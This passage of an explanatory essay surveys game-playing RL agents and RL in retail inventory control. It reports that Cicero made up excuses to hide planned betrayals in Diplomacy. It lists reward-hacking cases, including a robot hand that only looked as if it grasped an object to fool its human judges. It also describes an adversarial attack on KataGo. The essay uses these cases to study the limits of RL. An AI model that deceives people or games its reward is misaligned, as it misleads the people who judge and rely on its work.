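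Pluribus departed from professional play mainly by making "donk bets" far more often. A player makes a donk bet by ending one betting round with a call and then opening the next with a bet. Players had a low opinion of the move, hence the name. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* presents it as something people could learn from the program. That may well be right, but the evidence is weaker than for overbets. Pluribus won overall, but nobody has shown how much of the profit came from donk bets or whether professionals have adopted them.

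Brown and Sandholm estimate that computing the basic strategy would cost about $144 in rented computer time, which is very cheap for a game with six players and hidden cards.

By 2025 a self-play agent had also reached a superhuman level at Stratego, a two-player board game in which each player hides the ranks of their pieces. That doesn't necessarily mean it plays in ways that were new to Stratego experts.

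### AlphaStar and its human teachers

StarCraft II players gather resources, build armies and fight, all in real time. DeepMind's agent, AlphaStar, chooses from about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and makes thousands of decisions in a typical ten-minute game. The reward for winning comes only at the end.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) explains why trial and error struggles in StarCraft. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units might do better with aircraft, but using them takes a long series of correct steps, and a clumsy first attempt will lose to the ground army that the agent already commands well. The agent therefore learns to avoid aircraft.

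AlphaStar first learned to imitate human play from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked human players. It then improved through reinforcement learning that still encouraged human-like play. Training penalized it whenever its choices drifted from those of the imitation-trained version, and in some games gave it extra reward for constructing buildings and units in the same order as a human player had.

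Ordinary self-play has another problem in StarCraft, which resembles rock-paper-scissors. An agent can learn a strategy, then one that beats it, then one that beats that, and arrive back where it started. DeepMind dealt with this by keeping a league of frozen earlier versions, almost 900 by the end of 44 days of training. The main agents met each past opponent with a probability proportional to

(1 − x)ᵖ

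where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and p controls how strongly the choice favors difficult ones. An opponent that the agent always beats never comes up. The league also contained "exploiters," agents trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. It seems to have worked. Across the whole league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter and only about 200 among the main agents alone.

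AlphaStar then played anonymously on the public European server, with limits on its speed and its view of the map. It reached the top league, Grandmaster, with each of the game's three races and ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active players. In its last 30 games with each race, it won 25 as Protoss, 18 as Terran and 18 as Zerg. AlphaStar was still below the top StarCraft players, whereas AlphaGo and Libratus beat the best specialists available.

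To test how much AlphaStar depended on human games, Vinyals and colleagues trained several versions with different amounts of human data. They rated the versions on an Elo scale like the one used in chess, where a higher number means a stronger player.

| Version | Rating |
| --- | --- |
| A bot that does nothing | 0 |
| RL with no human data | 149 |
| The game's built-in "very easy" opponent | 418 |
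| The game's built-in "elite" opponent | 603 |
| Imitation of humans only | 936 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human build orders to follow as well | 1,540 |

AlphaStar became strong largely by staying close to how people already played. The version without human data was weaker than the opponent the game provides for beginners. Adding RL to imitation raised the rating by only 84 points when the agent was free to drift from human play, and penalizing that drift added another 380.

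These experiments used one map, one pairing of races and limited training, so they do not prove that an agent could never learn StarCraft from scratch. But with the methods and computing power DeepMind had in 2019, its StarCraft agents relied on human examples for some of the learning that self-play alone had provided in Go.

### Was AlphaStar's play new?

Diego Schwimer, a professional player known as Kelazhur, calls AlphaStar's play "unimaginably unusual" and wonders how much of the game professionals have really explored (DeepMind, *AlphaStar*, 2019). Dario Wünsch, another professional, known as TLO, lost 5–0 to an earlier version and said it had shown strategies he had not thought of before (The Next Web, 2019).

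The specific examples come mostly from that earlier version. According to PCGamesN, it built far more workers than usual, did not wall off its base early on, repeatedly attacked up ramps, and made large numbers of Disruptors, a slow but powerful unit. Any of these might be a discovery, but this version could see more of the map at once than a human can and faced looser limits on its speed. TLO was also playing a race he did not play professionally. Attacking up ramps might be a sound tactic, or it might work only for a player with unusually precise control. An early version with a human-like camera lost to the other professional in the demonstration, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz.

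The evidence from the later, fairer version has a different weakness. Its opponents did not know what they were playing, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not measure how well it would hold up against people who could play it repeatedly and look for flaws. Komincz says he could still spot some flaws. OpenAI Five, an agent for the team video game Dota 2, shows why this matters. *Domain-Level Explainability* (Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) quotes the professional player William "Blitz" Lee as saying that players had come to copy its style, yet Brown and Sandholm report that humans learned to beat it as they gained experience.

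AlphaStar's novelty was probably smaller than AlphaGo Zero's because, unlike AlphaGo Zero, it was penalized for unusual play throughout its training. Learning from human games isn't enough to explain the difference, since the AlphaGo that played move 37 had also started from them. There is also no particular StarCraft strategy that AlphaStar introduced and professionals then used against one another, as happened with the new corner sequences in Go. The extra workers are the most promising candidate. To settle the matter, someone would have to compare professional games from before and after 2019, much as Shin and colleagues did for Go.

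### Cicero's convenient excuses

Diplomacy is a board game in which each player controls a European power shortly before the First World War. Players negotiate, write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. Promises are not binding, so players have to cooperate with people who may be about to attack them. In a variant called Gunboat, players may not talk and have to infer one another's intentions from their moves.

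In 2022 Meta AI introduced two Diplomacy agents, Cicero for the full game and Diplodocus for the Gunboat variant. Both drew on human play as well as RL, because an agent that has practiced only with itself can settle on conventions that human partners do not share. The best account of their strategies comes from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, whose recollections Dharna and colleagues collected. This is one insider's testimony, but it is specific about what the agents did.

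Cicero negotiated in English. Meta designed it so that its messages matched its plans, and it generally did not lie about what it was going to do. When it planned to betray a player, it stopped messaging them, because the candidate messages it generated were honest about the plan and a filter rejected them all as bad strategy. On the next turn, if its plan still included working with that player, it often apologized and said it hadn't seen their message in time.

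The excuse was untrue, and it worked well as long as Cicero did not use it twice on the same person. It was not a new strategy, though it surprised people familiar with the system. Zijlstra supposes that Cicero learned it from human players, who often write such excuses after a silence.

### The risks that Diplodocus took

Germany traditionally relies on armies, but Diplodocus played it mainly as a naval power in the early game. Fleets are little use for defending Germany, so the strategy was to take Scandinavia and depended on France not attacking the weak western border. Zijlstra says this was extremely effective. Most French players passed up a chance to attack because a Germany full of fleets did not look like a threat to them.

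Diplodocus also gave up territory that people would defend. In one game as England, it abandoned its entire homeland and went after positions that were easier to hold, although this left it unable to build new units. It later recaptured the homeland and finished in a very strong position.

Zijlstra has adopted part of this. When he is under attack, he now moves to safer regions such as Scandinavia and Iberia instead of trying to hold his home centers, and he says this helped him match the agent's results for a long time in one tournament. He will not play the full German opening, although he suspects it would improve his average. Experienced players learn to wait and see who seems friendly before committing. This gives steadier results, and he would hate to throw away a game he would otherwise have done well in.

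An agent and a human expert can reasonably prefer different strategies. Suppose a cautious opening scores 30 points every time, while a bold one scores 80 in half of games and nothing in the rest, for an average of 40. An agent trained to maximize its average over a huge number of games will choose the bold opening, but someone who enters a few tournaments a year may prefer the reliable 30. Dharna and colleagues draw the same contrast and add that Libratus's overbets also looked uncomfortably risky to experts. In such cases, the agent may have found something that people missed, or its training may ignore risks that people have good reason to avoid, such as a shopkeeper who can go bankrupt only once.

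Diplodocus's tactics satisfy the first part of the definition, since experienced players had considered such risks and rejected them. But whether the tactics work depends on who else is playing. In the toy poker game, the bettor can announce the whole strategy in advance and the caller still can't do any better. Naval Germany, however, succeeds only while France stays away. If French players learned that a German fleet leaves the border open, they would attack, and the opening might become as bad as people had always thought. A price that is profitable only while rivals don't respond has the same weakness.

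## What made discovery possible in games?

DeepMind gave AlphaZero little besides the rules, which makes it a good case for studying what discovery depends on. It had an exact simulator, millions of practice games that each took little compute and could be lost without harm, a clear result at the end of each game, and an opponent that improved as it did. Nobody has removed these advantages one at a time to see which discoveries AlphaZero would still make, but other game-playing programs have lacked some of them, and their failures offer evidence about which ones matter.

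### An exact simulator

The rules of chess and Go are enough to build an exact simulator of each game. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before every move during training (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

A line of play that wins in an exact simulator also wins on a real board, even if nobody has ever tried it. This matters for discovery because new strategies tend to lead to situations that no records cover. Go has about 10¹⁷¹ possible positions. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (Igami, 2017) puts the number in AlphaGo's human data at about 256 million.

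When the simulator is only approximate, the agent faces what *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls the reality gap. Suppose the shopkeeper who buys goods for 6 and sells 20 a day at a price of 10 has records only for prices between 9 and 11. They show that she lost one sale a day for each 1 she added to the price. A simulator that extends this pattern predicts sales of 30 minus the price. A program searching it for the most profitable price will choose 18, with predicted sales of 12 and a profit of 144, compared with her present 80. But in the real shop, sales would fall to 5 at a price of only 14, so 18 looks better only because the simulator is wrong.

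A program that searches for the highest predicted profit tends to select strategies whose profit the simulator overestimates, and the errors are usually largest far from past practice. An approximate simulator can therefore be good enough for tuning a price between 9 and 11 but much less useful for finding a strategy that nobody has tried.

A system also has to practice the task it will perform. DeepMind used the same training method across games but trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each one. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on RL and games, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

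### Millions of cheap games

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, or about 1,400 a second, using 5,000 specialized chips. Its Go training took 34 hours and 21 million games.

In the interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, David Silver describes self-play as stacking "micro discoveries" millions of times over. Each may be tiny and therefore hard to detect. If a change lets a program win 51% of games against its former self, it takes about 10,000 games to barely distinguish the improvement from luck, because the standard error of the measured win rate is then half a percentage point. AlphaZero could play that many games of chess in seven seconds, while a shop that gets one profit figure a day would need 27 years to collect 10,000 of them.

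AlphaZero did not test its changes one by one like this, but the arithmetic shows the size of its advantage. The shop's customers would also have to stay the same for 27 years, and *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* lists change over time among the recurring problems of real systems. A retailer with thousands of products collects evidence much faster, but only about decisions it makes thousands of times. With few trials, an agent can still find a large improvement that takes one step, but it can't build a strategy out of hundreds of small improvements.

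### Freedom to lose

AlphaZero began by playing random moves. Even later in training, DeepMind added noise to its move probabilities so that it would sometimes explore moves with low ratings. Losing games as a result used up computer time but did no other harm.

According to *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, staying within safety limits can be much more important than earning the most reward in many real applications. A firm with this priority will allow only small departures from what it already does. It can then find any improvement reachable through a series of small steps that each improve results, but it will miss strategies that make things worse before they make them better. For example, a shop that would earn more as a members' club may first have to turn away its casual customers.

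However, freedom to experiment is not enough when there are too many things to try. A player in Diplomacy often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders on a turn. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows a position in which France is secure unless Austria finds one of only two sets of orders, which a random guess would hit about one time in a million. Adding random orders to the options the agent considered during training raised its rating only from 927 to 956, with a standard error of 13 on each figure. Trying small changes to orders that already looked good raised it to 1,023. An agent needs some guidance on where to look, which AlphaStar got largely from human games.

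### A clear result

AlphaZero scored 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It got no points for capturing pieces, so its reward did not discourage it from sacrificing a queen when that helped it win.

Some games are too long for this to work. In NetHack, a dungeon game, the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and escape with it. Agents succeed so rarely that they would learn nothing from a reward for this alone. Developers therefore use the game's points as the reward, which players also get for things like killing monsters and collecting gold. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

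They describe several similar cases:

- In a set of StarCraft battles, developers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back. The agents let the shields recover so that they could damage them again, instead of finishing off the enemy.
- A programmer rewarded a Pokémon-playing agent for seeing new screens, to encourage it to explore. It stayed in the starting town, where moving water and flowers kept changing the picture.
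- People judged from video whether a simulated robot hand had grasped an object. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only looked like a grasp.

These agents had a simulator and plenty of practice, but the practice made them better at something their developers didn't want. As with the boat in CoastRunners, the developers noticed because they could watch the agent and knew what it was supposed to do. The Pokémon programmer fixed the problem by requiring a bigger change in the picture. A firm may take much longer to notice that a pricing policy raises this quarter's revenue by driving away next year's customers.

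### An opponent that improves

AlphaZero always played against its own latest version, so its opponent was always as strong as it was. Early in training, a champion program would have beaten it whatever it tried, leaving it little to learn from. A fixed weak opponent is easier to learn from, but the agent may learn only to exploit that opponent's mistakes.

Diplomacy provides some evidence that agents play better after training against opponents who are also trying to win. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained one agent only to beat a fixed imitation of human players. It scored 18% against a varied group of other programs, where an even share among seven players is about 14%. Two versions of Diplodocus, which trained against simulated players that were also trying to win, scored 28%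 and 29%.

### Why self-play is safe in chess and poker

An agent that trains only against itself may learn a strategy that fails against other opponents. In two-player zero-sum games, this provably can't happen if the agent reaches an equilibrium.

Let u(x, y) be the amount player 1 wins, and player 2 loses, when player 1 uses strategy x and player 2 uses strategy y. Suppose one training run finds the equilibrium (x₁, y₁) and another finds (x₂, y₂). Then

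u(x₁, y₁) ≥ u(x₂, y₁) ≥ u(x₂, y₂) ≥ u(x₁, y₂) ≥ u(x₁, y₁)

The first and third inequalities hold because player 1 cannot gain by being the only player to leave an equilibrium. The second and fourth hold because player 2 cannot reduce player 1's winnings by doing the same. The chain starts and ends with the same quantity, so all the quantities in it are equal. This shared quantity, v, is the value of the game.

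Player 1 can use x₁ against any opponent and expect at least v, because no strategy y does better against x₁ than y₁ does. Likewise, y₂ concedes at most v in expectation. So x₁ and y₂ also form an equilibrium, even though they come from different training runs. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, calls this property interchangeability.

A developer can therefore train an agent in private, without knowing which opponent it will face or which equilibrium that opponent prefers. Igami observes that developers of game-playing programs pay little attention to multiple equilibria, which economists have to worry about when they study firms. The theorem explains why developers did not need to worry about them to win two-player zero-sum games.

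### Two firms and two delivery standards

Suppose two firms must each choose a delivery standard, A or B. Each gains 1 if they choose the same standard and 0 otherwise.

| | Firm 2 chooses A | Firm 2 chooses B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm 1 chooses A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Firm 1 chooses B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In one training run, both agents learn to choose A, and in another, both learn to choose B. Both outcomes are equilibria and give the agents the highest possible score. But if firm 1 uses its agent from the first run and firm 2 uses its agent from the second, firm 1 chooses A, firm 2 chooses B, and they earn nothing.

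Each agent has learned the right response to the partner it trained with, so more self-play with that partner will only reinforce what it learned. The developer can't find the right choice by analyzing the game either, because A and B are equally good and the right choice depends on what everyone else does. If 90% of firms already use B, an agent that learned A will earn an average of 0.1, while one that learned B will earn 0.9. Mismatches can also cause large losses. In one of Nash's examples, two players each gain 1 for a match and lose 10 for a mismatch.

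Most markets involve some choices like this, such as file formats, contract terms and how to respond to a rival's price cut. Some pricing agents likewise coordinate only with the partner they trained with.

### Diplomacy without human data

Bakhtin and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, DORA, to play Diplomacy entirely through self-play. They first tested it on a two-player version, where the theorem applies. DORA took 87% of the points over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck, even though the players could practice against it as much as they liked before the games that counted.

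It did much worse in the full seven-player game with no talking between players. Bakhtin and colleagues compared it with SearchBot, an agent built on human games. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) ranked SearchBot among the top 2% of human players on a popular website. An even share among seven players is 14.3%.

| One agent | Against six copies of | Score of the one agent |
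| --- | --- | --- |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the other run | The original DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot and DORA each did badly against six copies of the other, so DORA was not simply a weak player. The results between the two versions of DORA are even more telling, because the versions came from the same program and differed only in the random numbers used in training.

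Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to how Diplomacy players combine forces. One unit attacks and another supports it, and the support counts only if the two orders match exactly. Either player's unit could attack, so allies need a shared habit, and different groups can settle on different habits.

The seven players divide a fixed total, so the game is still zero-sum. But as in six-player poker, the two-player guarantee does not hold, because two players can gain together at the expense of a third.

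### Anchoring to human play

The 2022 work on Diplodocus dealt with this by keeping self-play close to human habits. In planning, each simulated player maximizes

expected reward − λ × (distance from human play)

where λ sets how strongly habit counts. The method ends up choosing each action a with probability proportional to

τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ)

where τ(a) is how often an imitation of human players chooses that action and Q(a) is its average reward.

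In the delivery example, suppose people choose B 90% of the time. Against them, A earns 0.1 on average and B earns 0.9. With λ = 1, the formula gives A a weight of 0.1 × e^0.1, or about 0.11, and B a weight of 0.9 × e^0.9, or about 2.21. The agent therefore chooses B about 95% of the time. Human habit determines which equilibrium the agent aims for, and the reward makes it choose that equilibrium more consistently than the people it learned from did.

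Bakhtin and colleagues then ran 200 games with 62 human participants, each game pitting one agent against six people. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged scores of 27% and 26%, each with a standard error of 4 points, and ranked first and third of 43 players. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The margins of error are too wide to establish that Diplodocus was better than the best humans, but DORA's result shows that an agent can be superhuman in the two-player game and only average in the full one.

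Starting from human play was not enough. Another agent first learned to imitate human players and then trained by self-play without the penalty. It drifted away from human habits and scored 15% against the group of programs, hardly better than DORA's 13%.

An anchor like this could also prevent discovery, since every new strategy departs from human play. Diplodocus reduced the problem by modeling other players as often staying close to human habits, while penalizing its own departures much less. This allowed unusual strategies such as the naval German opening. A firm with good records of how its customers and rivals behave could similarly model them on that behavior while giving its own policy more freedom to depart from past practice.

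### Superhuman programs with blind spots

The theorem protects an agent that plays an exact equilibrium, and trained programs only approximate one. DORA beat top humans at two-player Diplomacy, but an opponent that Bakhtin and colleagues trained to exploit it won about 90% of games.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a more famous case, in which a Go program was trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned to lure KataGo into building a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then captured the whole ring. KataGo did not detect the danger in time. The attacker won 97% of games against a version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, although 64 are enough for superhuman play. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

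Amateurs easily learn to defend against the attack on Go programs, so it looked like something developers could fix. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested several repairs by training new attackers against the repaired programs.

| Repair | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice on examples of the attack (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
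| The same, with more examples (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training attackers and defenders in turn | 512 | 81% |
| The same | 65,536 | 42% |

The repaired programs had learned to handle the attacks they had seen. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, but the one that won 91% of games was different and got KataGo to give away two stones. Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with another did not remove the weakness either. The attackers also needed little computation. The one that won 81% of games used less than 5% as much as the program it beat.

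Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play leaves these errors uncorrected. A program that meets only opponents that play as it does may never reach the positions it misjudges. They have not proved this, but it fits the evidence better than the explanation that one kind of network is at fault.

The discoveries in Go still hold up, since professionals have tested the new corner sequences against one another for years. But a high average score is weak evidence of how a policy will fare against someone looking for its flaws. The attackers could query KataGo's network as often as they liked. A rival firm would rarely have such access, but a firm that posts its prices publicly every day gives rivals and customers plenty to study.

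### What to check in an economic problem

The record in games suggests asking these questions before expecting an agent to discover a new strategy in a business:

- Has the simulator correctly predicted the result of something the firm had never tried before?
- How many trials can the agent complete before the market changes, and would that many reveal an improvement of the size the firm hopes for?
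- What would the worst trial cost, and could the firm undo it?
- Does the score measure what the owners want, and does it arrive soon enough to learn from?
- Do the simulated customers and rivals respond to the agent as real ones would?
- Do agents from separate training runs still do well when they meet one another, or when they meet people?
- Has anyone with time and a good reason to succeed tried to beat the finished policy?

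## What have learning agents found in supply chains?

Ordering stock is the business problem closest to a closed game, and large retailers now let RL systems do it. Most of the reported gains seem to come from tuning familiar rules. The best candidate for a new strategy comes from a different method, in which a language model writes ordering formulas and a simulator scores them. So far, the evidence for the strategy consists of simulations and a proof.

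### The base-stock rule

Suppose our shopkeeper has to choose how much stock to hold before she knows how many customers will come. Each unit she is short costs her 0.9, mostly in lost profit, and each unit left over costs 0.1 in storage and tied-up money. Adding one more unit to a stock of S saves 0.9 if demand turns out to be above S, and wastes 0.1 otherwise. She should keep adding units until the two sides balance:

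0.9 × P(demand > S) = 0.1 × P(demand ≤ S)

This happens when demand has a 90% chance of being S or less. In general, if each unit short costs b and each unit left over costs h, the right percentile is b / (b + h). If demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the 90th percentile is about 126.

The base-stock rule turns this target into a policy:

order = max(target − stock on hand and on the way, 0)

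With 80 units on hand or on the way, she orders 46. If deliveries take time, the target has to cover demand until the next order could arrive, but the rule is otherwise the same. Xie and colleagues note that this kind of rule is optimal when each day's demand is independent and customers wait for goods that have run out. In that case, an RL agent can at best learn the right targets.

### Where theory has no exact answer

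The optimality result depends on customers waiting when the shelf is empty. If they do, the shopkeeper's stock when today's order arrives will equal everything she now has or has ordered, minus the demand in between. The timing of the earlier deliveries makes no difference. But if customers buy elsewhere, a unit that arrives tomorrow may save a sale that a later one would miss, so the best order depends on the whole delivery schedule. With a six-day delay, she has to track the stock on the shelf and six daily deliveries. If each of these seven quantities can be anything from 0 to 100, there are about 10¹⁴ combinations.

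*Agentic Discovery of Simple Symbolic Inventory Policies* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes what researchers know about two extreme cases. When lost sales cost far more than storage, the base-stock rule is close to optimal. When the delivery delay is very long, ordering the same amount every time, regardless of stock, is close to optimal. The capped base-stock rule combines the two by following the base-stock rule but never ordering more than a fixed amount.

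There is no exact formula for cases between these extremes, and generally none when a firm can choose between a cheap, slow supplier and an expensive, fast one, or has to divide stock among several warehouses. These problems are the natural places to look for new strategies because a better rule may exist.

### Replaying past demand

A firm can replay past demand against any ordering policy because its orders hardly affect what customers want. If 30 people wanted the product on Monday, a shopkeeper can calculate what she would have sold and had left over with a stock of 20, 30 or 50. A learning agent can therefore test every possible order against one day of demand, so it does not need to explore.

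The same arithmetic shows how the total cost would change if each order were slightly larger. Amazon's method trains a neural network directly on this information. According to *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, this makes the task much like ordinary supervised learning, with essentially one setting to tune.

But replaying past demand offers much less practice than the rules of Go, which can generate new games without limit. An agent that replays last year's demand a million times sees the same holidays and fashions every time.

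Replay also becomes unreliable in several situations:

- **Stockouts.** The firm has to estimate the demand it missed when the product ran out. These tend to be the busiest days, which matter most for estimating a 90th percentile.
- **Random delays.** Xie and colleagues train their policy with a fixed delay for each product, and warn that such a policy may hold too little stock if real delays vary a lot.
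- **Suppliers who react.** If a large retailer starts ordering in bigger bursts, its suppliers may deliver more slowly or raise their prices. Past records cannot show this.
- **Customers who remember.** Barati and Hu (2026), in *gym-invmgmt*, a set of test problems for ordering methods, include scenarios where a stockout reduces later demand. Customer goodwill falls by 10% in each period with a stockout and recovers by 1% in each period without one, so one bad period takes about eleven good ones to repair.

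### Early results, Amazon and JD.com

In 2022 Gijsbrechts and colleagues applied deep RL to three of the hard problems: lost sales with delays, two suppliers, and supply chains with several levels. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning* says the method performed on par with common heuristics, which are practical rules not proven optimal. It adds that most studies of this kind use algorithms that need careful tuning. A firm using such an algorithm would have spent considerable effort to perform about as well as it could have with an existing rule.

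RL is even less useful when a problem is small enough to solve exactly. Rawat finds that exact dynamic programming, which calculates the best action for every situation, generally matches or beats RL in simulations where it is feasible.

Amazon's researchers report in the same 2025 paper that their replay method succeeded in experiments at the company. They also tested a generic version on several classic problems, including managing perishable goods and ordering from two suppliers. The agent saw only one demand history per product, as a real firm would, and did not know the underlying distribution. It matched or beat the standard benchmarks with almost no tuning. The learned policies had many properties that theorists had already derived, so the agent rediscovered known results, as AlphaGo Zero did with human corner play.

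At the Chinese retailer JD.com, Qi and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict the orders that would have been best in hindsight, and it performed well in field trials. This was deep learning but not RL, because the network learned from answers calculated in advance.

A newer JD.com system does use RL. *ORPR* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) first trains a network on orders from a conventional optimization model, then adjusts the network with RL, using the same model as a guide. In a field experiment in September 2025, the system placed orders for 331 products across meat snacks, egg snacks, and cakes and pastries. Compared with the incumbent algorithm, it cut the time goods spent in stock by 5.27 days, raised the in-stock rate by 2.29% and reduced holding costs by about 30%.

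Those gains are large, and a change of priorities alone is unlikely to explain them, since availability improved with less stock. But the test was narrow, covering only one month of snacks. The training also pulls the network toward a conventional model's orders, so better tuning is a more likely explanation than a new strategy.

### DeepStock at Alibaba

Alibaba's system, DeepStock, has the best-documented large deployment. Its designers constrained the network's output in two ways. The network chooses the target for a base-stock rule, and it must express that target as a weighted sum of five quantities: recent demand, longer-term past demand, a near forecast, a more distant forecast, and a constant. For example, if it gives a weight of 0.4 to recent demand of 100, 0.9 to a forecast of 120, and zero to the rest, the target is 40 + 108 = 148. With 80 units in stock or on the way, the order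 is 68. The weighted sum lets one network handle products that sell 10 units a week and products that sell 10,000, because the weights can stay similar while the quantities change.

Xie and colleagues tested these structures on Alibaba's past data. They trained on 50,000 demand histories from July to September 2024 and tested on 5,000 from February to April 2025. One learning method was DDPG, a standard RL algorithm that learns to estimate the long-run cost of each action, and the other was the replay method used at Amazon. In training, Alibaba treated one percentage point of stockouts as equivalent to roughly two days of stock, so the two measures can be combined. The table compares each version with DDPG using both structures, and positive numbers mean worse results.

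| Learning method | Structures imposed | Extra stockouts (percentage points) | Extra days of stock | Combined, in days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDPG | None | 10.1 | 6.1 | 26.3 |
| DDPG | Base-stock | 6.0 | 6.5 | 18.5 |
| DDPG | Weighted sum | 4.4 | −0.4 | 8.4 |
| DDPG | Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replay method | None | 2.1 | −1.3 | 3.0 |
| Replay method | Base-stock | 2.2 | −2.8 | 1.6 |
| Replay method | Weighted sum | 1.7 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
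| Replay method | Both | 1.9 | 0.2 | 4.1 |

DDPG performed very poorly on its own, but adding both structures made it the best method. Without either structure, the replay method came fairly close to the best result, and adding both made it slightly worse. So human theory greatly improved one algorithm but did not improve learning in general. Each version had only ten rounds of tuning, which took about a day per round for DDPG, and more tuning might have narrowed the gap.

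In Alibaba's July 2024 pilot on problem products, the stockout rate also fell by 0.83%, so cutting stock time by nine and a half days did not lead to more stockouts. Products chosen because they are in trouble often recover somewhat anyway, so the policy may have caused only part of the improvement.

In April 2025 Alibaba extended the policy to all imported products and 87% of domestic ones. That left no good control group, so the company simulated what the old system would have done under the actual demand and delays. Based on this comparison, Alibaba reported that the policy cut stock time by an average of one day for imports and two days for domestic products. Such a simulation is more trustworthy for ordering than for pricing.

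Some details suggest that the gain came from tuning rather than discovery. It was larger for domestic products, partly because the old system searched less thoroughly for good orders for them. Among domestic products, the fastest sellers gained about four days and the slowest about half a day. The old system already used RL for some products, so part of the comparison is between an older learned policy and a newer one.

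By October 2025, DeepStock was ordering every product that Alibaba itself stocks and sells on Tmall, more than 100,000 products in about 20 warehouses. Alibaba estimates that the April improvement reduces inventory by 350 million yuan, assuming average inventory of 5 billion yuan, and saves about 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs. Replacing separate models for different product groups with a single network may matter just as much to the company, because the older RL system needed a dedicated team of scientists.

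### Recent benchmarks

In Barati and Hu's 22 main scenarios, stochastic programming performed best among the methods without advance knowledge of the future. It considers many possible paths of future demand and picks the order that does best across them. The best learned policy performed worse but chose orders much faster. The comparison somewhat favored stochastic programming, because the winning version had access to the demand model and the learned policies had to handle every scenario without retraining. Still, a firm with good forecasts and enough computing time may not need a learned policy.

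*Delayed Heuristic-Behavior-Target Coupling for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning in Inventory Control* (Li, Cheng and Han, 2026) studied the choice between a slow supplier and an expensive fast one. The agent could order zero to eight units from each, so it had only 81 possible actions, but standard RL methods still sometimes produced policies with extremely high costs. Li and colleagues then added guidance from a planner that simulated the consequences of each possible order over 1,000 periods, which fixed many of the bad policies. Results like these are about whether an agent can learn to do the task competently. It has to do so reliably before its departures from normal practice are worth studying.

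### Ordering rules written by language models

A language model can also search for ordering rules directly. It proposes a formula, a conventional optimizer chooses the numbers in it, and a simulator calculates the cost. The language model then tries to improve the best formulas. *InvEvolve* (2026) adds statistical checks that a rule must pass before a firm uses it. Such a search produces a short formula, which is much easier than a neural network for specialists to compare with the rules they know.

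In *Automated Design of Inventory Policy with Large Language Models*, Yang, Baxi and colleagues (2026) started such a search from the base-stock rule in 30 lost-sales problems. After ten rounds, the best formulas cost 30% less on average than a well-tuned base-stock rule, measured on the demand data used in the search. The saving grew from 15% with a delay of two periods to 44% with six.

Yang and colleagues say that some of the formulas are, to their knowledge, new to research on lost sales. They chose three for a wider test on 10,064 other problems, refitting the numbers each time. One of the three was

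order = min(cap, max(target − stock on hand and on the way, 0))

which is the capped base-stock rule that researchers already knew. It did best on average, cutting costs by 22.6%, compared with 22.1% and 21.8% for the others. So a firm could have had the whole average gain from a published formula. The language model may also have read about the capped rule in its training data, in which case even "rediscovery" is too generous. The other two formulas did better than the capped rule when demand was highly variable, so they may still be useful additions.

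Chen and colleagues found a better candidate. One of their rules can be written as

order = min(cap, K × min(S − stock on hand and on the way, F − last order))

with a negative result counting as zero. S is the usual target, F limits the combined size of two consecutive orders when K is 1, and K controls how strongly the firm responds to a shortage. Suppose K is 1, the cap is high, S is 126 and the shopkeeper has 80 units in stock or on the way. The base-stock rule orders 46. If her last order was 50 and F is 70, the new rule orders only 20. The earlier order will help to meet demand, so some of the new one can wait.

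A variant that uses several recent orders did best in simulations with delays of 2 to 15 periods, beating the capped base-stock rule and formulas from *InvEvolve* and Yang and colleagues. The reported 42.3% improvement over the strongest rival is a reduction in a gap score, not in cost. The score measures how far a rule's cost lies above the lowest cost that any tested rule achieved, with extra weight on the worst cases. If the rival scored 1%, the new rule would score about 0.6%, a difference of only 0.4% of cost.

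Chen and colleagues also prove that a simplified version beats every capped base-stock rule in a broad class when the delay is three periods. In this version, the firm waits one period after ordering a unit before ordering another. The wait saves a period of storage and normally loses a sale only if demand for two units arrives in quick succession.

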